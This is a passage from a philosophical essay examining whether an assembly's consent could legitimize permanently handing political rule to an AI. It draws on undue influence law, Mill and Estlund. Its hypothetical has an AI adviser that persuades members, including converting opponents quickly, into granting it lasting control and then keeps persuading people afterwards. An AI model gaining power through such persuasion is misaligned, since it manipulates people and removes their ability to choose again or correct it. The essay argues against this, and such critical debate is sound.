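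English courts are more suspicious when a trusted adviser gains from the advice. If someone gives their house to a person they depend on for guidance, a court may presume undue influence without proof of lies or threats. The recipient can often rebut the presumption by showing that the giver took independent advice. An AI that had advised assembly members for months and then received lasting control would be in a similar position. Independent advice might be hard to find if most advisers relied on the same few models.

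Even free and informed consent may have limits. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people can't validly sell themselves into slavery, because the principle of freedom can't require that they be free to give up their freedom. Rule by a benevolent AI might otherwise be nothing like slavery, but it would share the feature Mill objected to, because people who chose it would give up their freedom to choose again.

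The members would also be deciding for people who had not agreed, including the 31 who voted no, the public outside the assembly and everyone born later. Estlund requires political authority to have a justification acceptable from every qualified point of view, though he doesn't require unanimous consent. He disqualifies views such as the belief that one race has a right to rule the others, but a view can be mistaken and still qualify. The view that people should govern themselves, even if AI would govern better, would almost certainly qualify.

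A person's objection to AI succession would still count even if they had lost every argument with an AI. Estlund thinks reasonable citizens may refuse to surrender their moral judgment on important matters to anyone, however wise. Supporters of succession could point out that existing governments also rule over people who object to them. But those people can hope to win the next vote, which gives them a reason to accept defeat that a permanent handover could not offer.

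If people were glad of the handover afterwards, that might not make up for any weakness in their original consent, even if supporters hope it would. The AI would still be talking to them, and if it could win over half its opponents in 14 minutes, nobody could easily tell whether people's contentment came from a good life under AI or from years of further persuasion.
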